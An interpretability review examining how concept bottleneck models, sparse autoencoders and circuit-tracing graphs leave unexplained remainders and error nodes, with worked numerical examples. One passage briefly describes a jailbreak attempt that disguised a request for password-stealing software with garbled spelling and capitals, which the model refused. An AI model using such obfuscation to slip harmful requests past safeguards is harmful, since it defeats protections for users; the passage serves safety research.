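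For scene classification with ResNet50, the remainder averaged 65.9%. Zhou and colleagues call this figure the remainder's magnitude and conclude that most of the network's behaviour lies outside the concepts. If the figure is a share of the weight vector's length, the concepts cover roughly 57% of the squared length (1 − 0.659²), so how much they appear to explain depends on whether length or squared length is used.

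Part of the remainder comes from the rule that every s must be positive, which Zhou and colleagues adopted because people find negated concepts harder to understand. With the weights (1, −4) from the first section and one named concept along each axis, IBD can use only the first concept, so the remainder is (0, −4). Without the rule, the second concept would explain this remainder perfectly with a weight of −4.

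Without restrictions on the weights, however, a small remainder would prove little, because ResNet18's final activation has only 512 numbers, fewer than the 660 directions. Random concepts can work well in a PCBM for the same reason. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the remainder may never reach zero, even with a vast dictionary, because a network may use visual features that match no natural human concept.

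### ELUDE: labels first, then a few unlabelled features

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ELUDE*, allow negative weights and compress whatever is left into a few numbers. The name stands for "Explanation via Labelled and Unlabelled DEcomposition". ELUDE takes a trained classifier and fits its predicted classes in two steps. Let t be a list of zeros and ones recording which attributes people marked in an image, and let ŷ be the class that the network predicts. The first step chooses W to minimise

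total loss(W t, ŷ) + λ · (sum of the absolute weights in W),

where λ sets how strongly the penalty pushes weights to zero. The second step freezes W and chooses U and V to minimise

total loss(W t + V U a, ŷ).

U has only r rows, so it reduces the activation a to r unlabelled features, and V turns those features into class scores. The order of fitting matters, as in PCBM-h, because V U could otherwise copy the network's final layer.

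The attributes come from human labels, whereas the concept scores in PCBM-h come from the network. "Explained" therefore means that the labels predict the network's answer. If "bed" predicts the answer "home or hotel", the network may be detecting beds, or the carpets and lamps that usually accompany them.

Ramaswamy and colleagues applied ELUDE to a ResNet18 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They first grouped its answers into indoor and outdoor. Six attributes (sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling) were enough to predict 95.7% of the answers, while a linear classifier on the whole activation predicted 97.7%.

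With 16 groups of scenes, 29 attributes predicted 46.2% of the network's answers, and the linear classifier reached 78.0%. The attributes recovered 99.0% of the network's "home or hotel" answers and 93.5% of its "commercial buildings or towns" answers, but none of its answers for seven other groups, including indoor transport and industrial sites. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the uneven mix of images partly explains these differences. A fit that defaults to "home or hotel" when the attributes don't clearly indicate another group would do very well on that group, so the 46.2% needs to be compared with the score for always giving the most common answer.

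ELUDE's attributes explained less of the network's behaviour when the task had finer scene categories. For the task with all 365 scenes, ELUDE used 660 attributes. Of the 121 scenes that the network predicted more than 25 times, the attributes never led to the right prediction for 46, and they recovered more than 80% of the network's predictions for only eight, such as bedroom, kitchen and skyscraper.

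Unlabelled features restored much of the difference. On the 16 groups, four features raised the share above 70% and eight raised it above 75%. With 365 scenes, 32 features gave over 65% and 64 gave over 70%. A linear layer with 16 outputs never needs more than 16 features, so using eight compresses it by at most a factor of two. Most of the reduction from the activation's 512 numbers comes from the small number of classes.

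Ramaswamy and colleagues also analysed a concept bottleneck trained on CUB, with 112 attributes and 200 bird species. The true attribute labels predicted only 29.4% of the bottleneck's answers, and adding eight unlabelled features raised this to over 80%. On average, ELUDE's explanation and the bottleneck's own weights shared only two of their ten most important attributes for a species. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the bottleneck's attribute scores carry extra information, the leakage described earlier. Leakage may be less severe than the 29.4% suggests, since the bottleneck's answers also depend on its mistakes about a bird's attributes, which the true labels can't reproduce. The labels predicted slightly fewer of an ordinary ResNet18's answers (26.6%), and its explanation needed 32 unlabelled features.

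The ELUDE paper also misreports a figure for IBD. A footnote gives 65.9% as the share IBD explains, but in Zhou and colleagues' paper 65.9% is the size of the remainder.

### What people saw in the unlabelled features

To interpret a feature, Ramaswamy and colleagues looked at the images for which its value was highest and lowest. When there were only one or two features, they saw no clear theme. With four, one feature was highest for castle-like buildings and another was lowest for people eating. With eight, they found themes such as shop windows and golf courses, and in a related experiment, bowling alleys. They suggest that people could label such concepts and add them to the attributes, so that fewer unlabelled features would be needed.

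That proposal offers a good way to test a name such as "castle-like building". If the name is right, labelling images for it and refitting ELUDE should raise the share that attributes explain and lower the number of features required. Looking at the top images gives much weaker evidence for a name, because people readily find themes in small sets of pictures. A fair comparison would include the top images for random directions.

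The individual features are also partly arbitrary. Suppose u₁ is high for castles, u₂ is high for people eating, and a class score is 2u₁. If we replace these features with p = u₁ + u₂ and q = u₁ − u₂, the class score becomes p + q and the predictions stay the same, but the images with the highest p show a mixture of castles and meals. ELUDE's loss is the same for both versions. It determines only the space that the features span, so the directions that people look at depend on the details of training.

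Some names also explain very little. In the bird model, one feature was highest for roadrunners and another was lowest for rock wrens. The attributes had never predicted either species correctly, so the features apparently came to detect the species themselves. Saying that the model predicts "roadrunner" because its roadrunner feature is high only repeats the prediction. The name "castle-like building" is more useful because it could apply to several kinds of scene.

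Ramaswamy and colleagues stress that the unlabelled features remain important, and warn against calling a model sufficiently interpretable just because it has only a few of them.

### Res-CBM: learned vectors that should end up near words

Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, build the naming into training. Their model, Res-CBM, uses CLIP's word embeddings as concept vectors, as some PCBMs do. It starts with a base bank of a few hundred words and adds D vectors with random starting values. If W holds the word embeddings and U the additional vectors, the class scores are

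C(W a) + R(U a),

where C and R are linear classifiers. Each batch of images updates the model twice. The first update fits C using the words alone. The second keeps C fixed and fits R and U to improve the combined prediction.

Res-CBM then trades the unnamed vectors for named ones. It removes one vector from U and adds a new vector v to the concept part. During the first update, v is trained to minimise

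classification loss + α · (1 − average similarity of v to its M nearest candidate words),

plus a penalty on the classifier's weights. Shang and colleagues took the candidates from the nouns and adjectives in a large set of annotated images, and used M = 5 and α = 0.1. The process repeats until U is empty.

The new vector starts at the average of the base bank's embeddings plus some noise, not at the vector it replaces, and training moves it to wherever it helps the concept part most. Nothing requires "nectar" to mean what the removed vector meant, so Res-CBM fills the gap in accuracy with new concepts without identifying what the old remainder encoded.

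Adding 30 concepts per task raised accuracy on all six datasets with attribute labels. The first five are from the LAD collection. The last column shows how far the new concepts closed the accuracy gap to a linear classifier on the whole activation, as a share of that gap.

| Task | Base words | After discovery | Linear classifier | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.790 | 0.898 | 0.943 | 70% |
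| Electronics | 0.771 | 0.805 | 0.866 | 35% |
| Fruit | 0.436 | 0.662 | 0.739 | 75% |
| Hairstyles | 0.143 | 0.386 | 0.492 | 70% |
| Vehicles | 0.755 | 0.830 | 0.867 | 67% |
| CUB (birds) | 0.599 | 0.624 | 0.721 | 21% |

On every dataset except the bird one, Res-CBM outperformed a bottleneck trained on the dataset's own attribute labels. Shang and colleagues say that building a suitable candidate bank for such fine-grained categories remains difficult.

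These gains are weak evidence that the names are correct, since random directions can also raise accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Res-CBM had ten unnamed vectors for ten classes, which is enough for R(U a) to equal any linear classifier on the activation. At that stage, the model is therefore as flexible as PCBM-h.

### Accuracy per letter

Shang and colleagues also introduced a score for how economically a model uses its concepts, called concept utilisation efficiency:

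CUE = 10,000 × accuracy / (number of concepts × average letters per concept).

The denominator is the total number of letters in the bank. The supplement to *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* explains that counting letters discourages compounds such as "green leaf", which would otherwise count as one concept, and favours common words such as "dog" over rare ones such as "canidae".

On CIFAR-100, Res-CBM scored 2.54 and the next-best method, a version of PCBM, scored 1.36. On CIFAR-10, the PCBM scored slightly higher than Res-CBM (5.11 to 5.09), even though its accuracy was lower (0.804 to 0.880). The PCBM had 175 concepts on CIFAR-10, while Res-CBM had 247.

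CUE is easy to raise by making the model worse. A bank that contains only the word "dog" can reach at least 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 by guessing, which gives a CUE of 10,000 × 0.1 / 3, or 333. The score is therefore useful only for comparing models of similar accuracy. It also doesn't measure whether the words are right, since renaming "nectar" as "harbor" leaves it unchanged.

### From a vector to a word

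The similarity term doesn't necessarily pull a vector onto a word. Suppose M is 2 and the two nearest words lie 60° apart. A vector on one word has similarities of 1 and 0.5, which average 0.75. A vector halfway between them has a similarity of 0.87 to both, so its average is higher. Shang and colleagues chose several candidates because vectors with only one candidate tended to get stuck on it, and they rely on the classification loss to determine which word the vector approaches.

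A learned vector can closely match a word's embedding and still rank images differently. Suppose the word's embedding is (1, 0) and the learned vector is (0.9, 0.436), so their similarity is 0.9. An image with activation (2, 3) scores 3.1 on the vector and 2 on the word, while an image with activation (3, 0.5) scores 2.9 on the vector and 3 on the word. The first image therefore ranks higher on the vector but lower on the word. Naming the vector after the word hides the difference between them, which is a new remainder, inside a named concept.

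The direct way to measure this loss is to replace each learned vector with the embedding of its name, keep the rest of the model fixed and see how the predictions change. The table above instead compares the base bank with the enlarged one, and none of the paper's equations includes such a replacement. Shang and colleagues report that with a low α the vectors end up far from every word, which they compare to choosing words at random, and that accuracy is then poorer. This makes most sense if the words eventually replace the vectors, and it suggests that a bad match hurts accuracy.

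The replacement test would reveal a name that doesn't fit its vector, but the word could still mislead a reader. In one of the paper's examples, the model confuses honeybees with dragonflies when it has only the base words, and adding the concept "nectar" separates them. Shang and colleagues explain that honeybees often gather nectar from flowers, but nectar is rarely visible in a photograph. The score may respond to flowers, or CLIP may place the word "nectar" close to pictures of bees. Comparing scores for photographs of dragonflies on flowers and honeybees on bare wood would separate these explanations. If the dragonflies score higher, "flower" is a better name, and if the honeybees do, the concept is close to being the class itself.

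In an example from Schmalwasser and colleagues, a labelling model always predicts "sky" and "clouds" together. Choosing the right name for a direction learned from these labels requires the same kind of test, using images that contain only one of the two.

### Automatic names and their checks

Liu, Zhang and Gu (2025), in *Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Models*, criticise Res-CBM for being limited to its candidate bank. In their HybridCBM, half of the concepts are phrases written by the language model GPT-3.5 and half are learned vectors. A small GPT-2 model, trained to turn CLIP embeddings back into text, then writes a phrase for each learned vector.

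They checked the phrases with two other language models. GPT-3.5 judged whether each phrase fitted one of the dataset's classes. GPT-4o looked at a photograph and judged whether the model's five top-scoring concepts had any relationship to it. These are the results on CUB, in per cent:

| Concepts | Phrase fits a class | Phrase relates to the image |
|---|---|---|
| Written in advance and selected | 38.3 | 48.5 |
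| Written in advance, chosen at random | 30.9 | 47.3 |
| Learned for accuracy only | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Learned with all additional losses | 32.8 | 46.2 |

The additional losses pull each vector towards its class name, keep the vectors distinct and make them, as a group, resemble the embeddings of the written phrases. Accuracy was 84.60% without these losses and 84.54% with them. A model in which nearly half of the top concepts have fitting names can therefore be about as accurate as one in which almost none of the learned vectors do.

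The 0.05% figure doesn't prove that those vectors are meaningless. They lie far from ordinary text embeddings, so the translator may have produced nonsense for directions that a person could have named from example images. The test behind the 46.2% figure was lenient. GPT-4o had to answer yes if a phrase had any relationship with the image, and the loss that pulls vectors towards class names makes this easy to satisfy. For a Laysan albatross, the top learned concepts included "black and white albatross" and "largest albatross species". Like ELUDE's roadrunner feature, these mostly restate the prediction and explain little about why the model made it.

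Neither check tests the vector itself. A phrase can suit a photograph even if the vector responds to something else in it. Liu and colleagues tested a variant that replaced the learned vectors with captions generated from sample images of each class. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 81.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.4% to 60.7% on CIFAR-100. These drops show that plausible words can be a poor substitute for learned vectors, but they don't measure the loss from naming, because the captions were not names for those vectors.

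Another solution is to avoid using vectors that need names. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) contrasts its approach with DN-CBM, which learns concepts with a sparse autoencoder and names each one by finding the closest entry in a large vocabulary. A caption bottleneck classifies the image from a written caption and takes its concepts directly from the caption's words. This avoids mismatches between names and vectors, but the classifier can't use anything the caption leaves out. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, by contrast, leaves its side-channel values unnamed, and describes Res-CBM as attempting to associate its residual directions with concepts.

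### Names that may come later

Until someone has tested names for the features in a remainder, a user who sees their values can't tell what they indicate about the image. The model therefore shouldn't get credit yet for features that somebody may be able to name later. A remainder of eight features is still easier to investigate than one of 512, and ELUDE's features gave Ramaswamy and colleagues specific guesses to test.

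The HybridCBM results give strong reason to doubt the promise. The learned vectors received fitting names only after Liu and colleagues trained them to be nameable, which produced different vectors. Res-CBM also starts each named vector from scratch. This is reasonable for a new model, because its designers can choose what it uses. But IBD and ELUDE explain existing networks, whose remainders are already fixed. Replacing such a remainder with something easier to name would describe a different network.

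## Error nodes in circuit graphs of language models

The methods described so far rebuild a network's activation or output at one place, so each input has a single remainder. In circuit analysis of language models, researchers try to explain the computation in every layer, which leaves a remainder at every layer for every word of the text. They include these remainders in their diagrams as error nodes.

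A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. For each token it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which is not a remainder despite its name. Each layer adds to this list. Attention blocks add information from earlier tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) add the result of a nonlinear computation on the token's own list.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

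A sparse autoencoder (SAE) writes an activation x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε.

Each v is the direction of a feature, each f is that feature's strength, b is a constant and ε is the remainder. An encoder computes the strengths from x. Training makes ε small but also penalises the total strength of the features, so only a few are active for any one token. The dictionary in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) has 64 times as many features as there are numbers in the activation.

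People name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and at the tokens it makes more likely. When Marks and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate interpretability from 0 to 100, randomly chosen SAE features averaged 52.8 and randomly chosen neurons 32.6.

An SAE describes an activation but not how the network computed it. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) points out that following a feature through an MLP is difficult because the feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder avoids this problem by using sparse features to predict the MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP. Its remainder is the MLP's true output minus the prediction.

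A per-layer transcoder replaces one MLP. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the reconstructed MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

A circuit graph has a node for each important feature and an edge wherever one node has an estimated effect on another. The edges lead to an output, such as the predicted token's score (its logit).

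### Why errors grow from layer to layer

Suppose a network has three layers that each double their input, and each layer's reconstruction is 10% too low. An input of 1 should give 8, but the reconstructed network gives 1.8³, or about 5.8, which is 27% too low. In real networks, errors in different layers may partly cancel. But every transcoder after the first also receives an input that the original model would not have produced, and it was trained only on the original model's activations.

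In *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues measured the combined effect of replacing all the MLPs in an 18-layer research model with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Their largest CLT had 10 million features and an average normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. With this CLT, the most likely next token matched the original model's for 50% of the test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, because the researchers kept only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

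Adding an error term at every layer removes the discrepancy. Each error term is the true MLP output, taken from a run of the original model on the prompt, minus its reconstruction, and is added as a constant. The first layer's output is then exact, so the second layer receives the correct input, and so on up to the last layer.

In the doubling example, the error terms for an input of 1 are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and the corrected network gives exactly 8. If the input changes to 2 but the error terms stay the same, the corrected network gives about 13.8 instead of the original's 16. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that in real graphs, too, the corrected model behaves identically to the original only on the given input, because the error terms are specific to that input.

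### Error terms in Sparse Feature Circuits

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the output of every attention block and MLP in Pythia-70M, a small six-layer model, and on the residual stream after each layer. They included the error terms as nodes in the graph alongside the features.

To find the important nodes, they compared pairs of texts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Let m be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A node's indirect effect is the change in m for the first text when the node takes the value it has in the second:

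IE = m(first text, with the node's value from the second) − m(first text).

Computing this separately for every node would take too long. A quick estimate multiplies the node's change in value by the gradient, which is the rate at which m changes with the node. This can be inaccurate when the rate isn't constant. If m = a² and a goes from 1 to 3, the true effect is 8, but the gradient at the start is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4. Marks and colleagues used a slower method that averages the gradients at ten points along the way. In this example, the average is 3.8, so the estimate is 7.6.

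A feature node holds one number, while an error node holds a list of numbers as long as the activation. The error node's estimated effect is the sum of the effects of those numbers, so an estimate of zero could result from one effect of +5 and another of −5.

The error term also has to stay fixed when a feature changes. Suppose a feature's contribution falls by 2. Recalculating the error as x minus the reconstruction would raise it by 2 and leave the sum at x, so every feature would appear to have no effect. Marks and colleagues block the path from the features to the error when they calculate feature gradients.

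### Circuit faithfulness and completeness

Marks and colleagues test a circuit C by running the model with every node outside C set to its average value. If m(C) is the average result, m(M) the result for the full model and m(∅) the result with every node set to its average, then

circuit faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

For example, if the full model scores 5, the circuit scores 4 and the empty circuit scores 1, faithfulness is 0.75. Circuit completeness applies the same formula to all the nodes outside the circuit, so if they score 1.4, completeness is 0.1. The ideal values are 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness.

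The completeness score can reveal a missed mechanism. Suppose two pathways can each produce the right answer, and the circuit contains only one of them. Its faithfulness is 1, but its completeness is also 1, because the other pathway still produces the right answer when the circuit is removed.

Despite their names, these scores measure different things from faithfulness and concept completeness as defined earlier. Circuit faithfulness compares outputs, so it is closer to fidelity. It also uses averages, so a circuit that scores 6 and 2 on two texts gets a perfect faithfulness of 1 if the model scores 4 on each. Concept completeness allows a new predictor to learn from the concepts, and higher is better, whereas circuit completeness runs the original network on what the circuit leaves out, and lower is better. Ameisen and colleagues also cite Miller and colleagues, who found that faithfulness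 scores can change a lot with seemingly minor details of how researchers remove nodes.

Marks and colleagues tested their circuits on four kinds of subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "do" or "does" after "The athlete that the managers like". Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, measured from layer 2 onwards, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to explain half. This comparison favours the feature circuits, because one error node can hold as much information as a whole layer of activations, so they also tested the circuits with the error nodes removed.

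Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful any circuit could be. Removing the MLP and attention errors did less damage. The measurements of individual SAEs show a similar pattern. The last column gives the increase in the model's prediction loss when a reconstruction replaces the activation at one layer.

| Where the SAE is | Variance explained | Increase in loss |
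|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | 83–92% | 0.01–0.05 |
| MLP outputs | 85–99% | 0.06–0.15 |
| Residual stream | 85–96% | 0.24–0.58 |

The residual stream contains everything the earlier layers have added, so information missing from its reconstruction may have no other way to reach the output. An MLP's output is only one of those additions. Variance explained differs little among the three locations.

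In the completeness test, however, removing a few nodes from the feature circuit eliminated the model's performance, even with all the error terms left in place. The error terms were therefore necessary but not sufficient for the task, unlike the class token in the vision transformer discussed earlier, which was enough on its own.

Marks and colleagues kept only 86 nodes in their circuit for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, to make it small enough to label by hand. They describe some features that detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others that detect the relative clause and help carry this information to its end, and others that promote the matching verb form. The circuit had a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning it recovered about a fifth of the model's performance, and part of that came from error nodes rather than features that people can read.

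An incomplete circuit can still be useful for editing a model. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could use gender instead of profession. On a balanced set of biographies, its answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time. A person judged 55 of the 67 features in its circuit irrelevant to the task. Removing them raised the match with profession to 88.5% and lowered the match with gender to 54.0%, where 50% would mean no relationship. The error terms therefore seem to have carried little of the gender signal the classifier used. In the hybrid bottlenecks, by contrast, information about an unwanted concept could survive in the residual predictor.

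### Circuit Tracing

Ameisen and colleagues call the model with CLT features in place of its MLPs the replacement model. They draw their graphs from the local replacement model, a version corrected for one prompt. This version includes the error terms and keeps the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values from the original run. The attention patterns determine how much information each token takes from each earlier token, and the model divides its activations by the denominators to normalise them.

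With these quantities fixed, features interact linearly. An edge's weight is the source feature's activation times a fixed number, and the weights of a feature's incoming edges add up exactly to its input before the activation threshold is applied. Each feature therefore has attribution completeness, counting error nodes as contributors. The graph starts at the prompt's tokens and the error nodes and ends at the output.

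Two scores measure how much of the graph's influence comes from error nodes. Both use the absolute values of the edges, scaled so that the incoming edges of each node add up to 1. The replacement score is the total strength of all paths from the prompt's tokens to the output, where a path's strength is the product of its edges. The completeness score is the share of a node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over the features and the output. The average weights each feature by its influence on the output and gives the output a weight of 1.

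In an example graph with one token, one feature and two error nodes, A and B, the feature receives 3 units of input from the token and 1 from A, so 75% of its input comes from the token. The output receives 2 units (20%) from the token, 6 (60%) from the feature and 2 (20%) from B.

replacement = 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.65

completeness = (1 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.6) = 0.78

Deleting one or both error nodes and rescaling the remaining edges shows how much each of them costs:

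| Error nodes in the graph | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only A | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Only B | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Both | 0.65 | 0.78 |

The replacement score is lower than the completeness score because a path counts toward it only if no step comes from an error node. If each step in a five-step chain gets 10% of its input from an error node, the completeness score is 0.90 but the replacement score is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

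This helps explain one of Ameisen and colleagues' comparisons. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", they built one graph with a cross-layer transcoder and another with per-layer transcoders, each with 10 million features.

| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

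Errors supply about a fifth of the average node's input in both graphs. If 0.80 of the input at each step came from sources other than errors, two steps would give a replacement score of 0.64. With a share of 0.78, four steps would give 0.37. On a different prompt, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Much of the CLT's advantage may therefore come from shorter paths.

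Shorter paths are easier to read, but they can misrepresent the model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a path of seven Copenhagen features in successive layers, while the CLT replaces them with features in the first layer. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features also reinforce each other along the way. Ameisen and colleagues note that if the original model does this too, the CLT graph is unfaithful because it omits this interaction.

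Neither score accounts for the sign of an influence. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, the concept contributes +3 and the remainder −4. The replacement score would be 3/7, or 0.43, which doesn't show that the remainder reverses the answer.

The published scores also usually describe the full graph, which is too large to read. Ameisen and colleagues prune this graph and count the removed features as errors. For a prompt about an acronym, their default setting reduced a graph from 236 nodes to 55 and its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70. Their simplified diagrams show even less of the computation, and they deliberately did not measure how much of the model's behaviour those diagrams explain.

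### What an error node hides

In these graphs an error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced backwards to one stops there. If a feature gets most of its input from an error node, a reader can see which layer and token the influence came from, but not what caused it.

Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which error nodes make the graph useless. Someone used garbled spelling and capitals to disguise a request for password-stealing software, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, refused it. Features related to refusal were active at the start of the reply, but almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes. The graph could not show whether the model had recognised the request as malicious, reacted to the strange spelling, or both. The researchers expected a poor reconstruction because the text was unlike most of the CLT's training data. Poor reconstruction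 of unusual inputs is a serious limitation for safety research, which often studies them.

The missing inputs to error nodes are partly a design choice. Marks and colleagues also estimate effects on error nodes, so a reader of their graphs can trace an influence into an error node and out again, but still can't tell what the node represents.

The graphs also hold the attention patterns fixed, so they leave out how the model computes those patterns, and no error node marks the omission. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that this prediction comes from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that token because the word before it was "Aunt". A graph could score 1.00 for both replacement and completeness and still omit this step. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this limitation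 made their graphs essentially useless.

The researchers also describe problems with the features themselves. A graph normally shows only active features, although a feature's inactivity can explain an answer. For instance, a familiar name suppresses Haiku's "can't answer" features. Features can also be too specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", but no single feature was active on all of them.

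*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's companion paper on Haiku, says that the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), in which Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues review replications by several organisations, reports that in many cases there are too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

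### Checking a graph against the original model

The local replacement model matches the original model's output by construction, so Ameisen and colleagues check a graph by changing features in the original model and comparing the results with the graph's predictions.

The graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=" shows one pathway that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The answer was still about the right size, but its last digit was wrong. The 8 matches the last digit of 9 + 9, but the researchers warn against reading much into this, because suppressing the features for 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

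These case studies are a fairly lenient test. The researchers usually changed several features at once, looked mainly at the direction of the effect, and chose the layer where the intervention had the greatest effect. Setting features to zero was often too weak, so they set them to negative multiples of their original values. In one acronym example, setting a feature to −1 times its original value had only a minor effect on the output, but setting it to −5 times had a clear effect. Direct edges are also almost certain to pass, because with attention fixed they describe a linear effect that the intervention reproduces. The test is informative when it checks whether the effects continue through later features as predicted.

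Ameisen and colleagues also ran two broader tests. In the first, they removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The size of the effect had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence in the graph, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In the second, they made the same small change in the local replacement model and the original, and compared the resulting changes in activation. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the resulting changes was about 0.8, an angle of about 37°. The agreement got worse with each layer, especially in the size of the change.

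The local replacement model can respond to changes differently from the original, probably in part because its error terms stay constant while the computation they stand for can change in the original. Ameisen and colleagues also suspect the fixed normalisation. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better and gave higher graph scores, but models built with them responded to changes slightly less faithfully.

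### Attempts to reduce the error

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, looked for a better way to distribute a CLT's active features across the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base. With 10 active features per token in every layer, the CLT left 5–12% of the variance unexplained in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Their method instead selects the 360 strongest features for each token from all layers together. It assigned about 14 to layer 16 and fewer than one to the last layer.

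They compared it with three other designs. JumpReLU, the activation function that Ameisen and colleagues used, activates a feature when its input exceeds a learned threshold. The batch-wide design shares one budget among many tokens during training and uses thresholds afterwards. The graph scores are averages over 100 prompts.

| How the CLT selects features | Active per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
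|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| 10 in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Batch-wide budget | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| 360 across all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Even in the best of these designs, about 38% of the influence on the predicted token starts at error nodes. The same graphs have a completeness score of 0.902, which sounds much better.

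A smaller reconstruction error doesn't always improve the graph. JumpReLU has the worst reconstruction in the table but the second-best replacement score, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its larger number of active features. Lindsey and colleagues found that adding a direct linear connection to per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 reduced the reconstruction error without improving replacement scores. They think the connection may pass on errors from earlier layers. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that, on 300 conversations, a nested SAE had a slightly higher error per token than an ordinary one (0.167 compared with 0.162) but higher replacement and completeness scores.

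Researchers can also try to make the replacement model work without error terms. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) treats this as a separate goal from reconstruction, and counts the replacement score, despite its name, as a measure of reconstruction. In the graph, error terms correct each layer's output before the next layer runs, so a good score is weak evidence of how the model would behave without them. The paper measures that behaviour by how closely the whole replacement model's predictions match the original's, and argues that the two models should also respond to changes in the same way. Lindsey and colleagues found that training all the transcoders together brought the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's but did not raise the replacement score.

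*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model predicted the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time. The paper concludes that poor reconstruction can't explain why one type of circuit was missing from that model's graphs. The high agreement makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the replacement could reach the same token in a different way. The 98.7% figure also isn't comparable with the 50% that Ameisen and colleagues report, since they excluded prompts with easy answers.

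Larger dictionaries reduce the error only slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features in each layer lowered the unexplained variance by about 11%, and doubling the number active per token lowered it by about 9%. If the trend for the number of features continued far beyond the fourfold range they tested, halving the unexplained variance would take a dictionary about 76 times as large.

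## What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

The estimate of a dictionary 76 times as large assumes that the error keeps falling as the dictionary grows. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found signs of a floor. They trained SAEs of different sizes on one layer of GPT-4, keeping only the k strongest features for each token. For a dictionary of n features, this formula fitted the share of variance left unexplained:

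exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The second term doesn't depend on the dictionary size, n. With 128 active features, this term is about 0.18, and the whole formula gives an error of 0.34 for a dictionary of 131,072 features. If the fit holds for much larger dictionaries, just over half of that error would remain however large the dictionary is. Gao and colleagues suggest that unstructured noise in the activations could cause this remaining error.

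Other causes are possible, and they have different consequences for someone using the dictionary. If the remainder consists of features the SAE hasn't learned yet, a larger dictionary will eventually capture it. If it is noise the model ignores, nobody needs to explain it. But it may also contain structure that a short sum of fixed directions can't represent, or errors the SAE introduces. More features would not fix either problem, even if the model's answers depended on what was lost.

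### Splitting the error with a linear map

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to separate these possibilities. They used publicly released SAEs, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE they fitted a matrix B that predicts the remainder r from the activation a as closely as possible. This splits the remainder in two:

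linear error = B a

nonlinear error = r − B a

They fitted B on 150,000 tokens and measured the result on 97,000 others.

Suppose an activation has three coordinates, each carrying one feature, and the dictionary contains only the first two features. The remainder is then (0, 0, a₃), and a matrix that keeps only the activation's third coordinate predicts it perfectly. Missing features therefore tend to produce error that a linear map can predict from the activation. When the SAE assigns the wrong strength to a feature in its dictionary, the error comes from its nonlinear encoder and is usually harder to predict with a linear map.

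The linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the remainder, depending on the SAE, which the paper summarises as about half. The figure was lower for larger dictionaries. However, when the dictionary grew and the number of active features stayed the same, the nonlinear error in the middle layers remained a roughly constant share of the activation's variance. In the other layers examined, this share fell somewhat.

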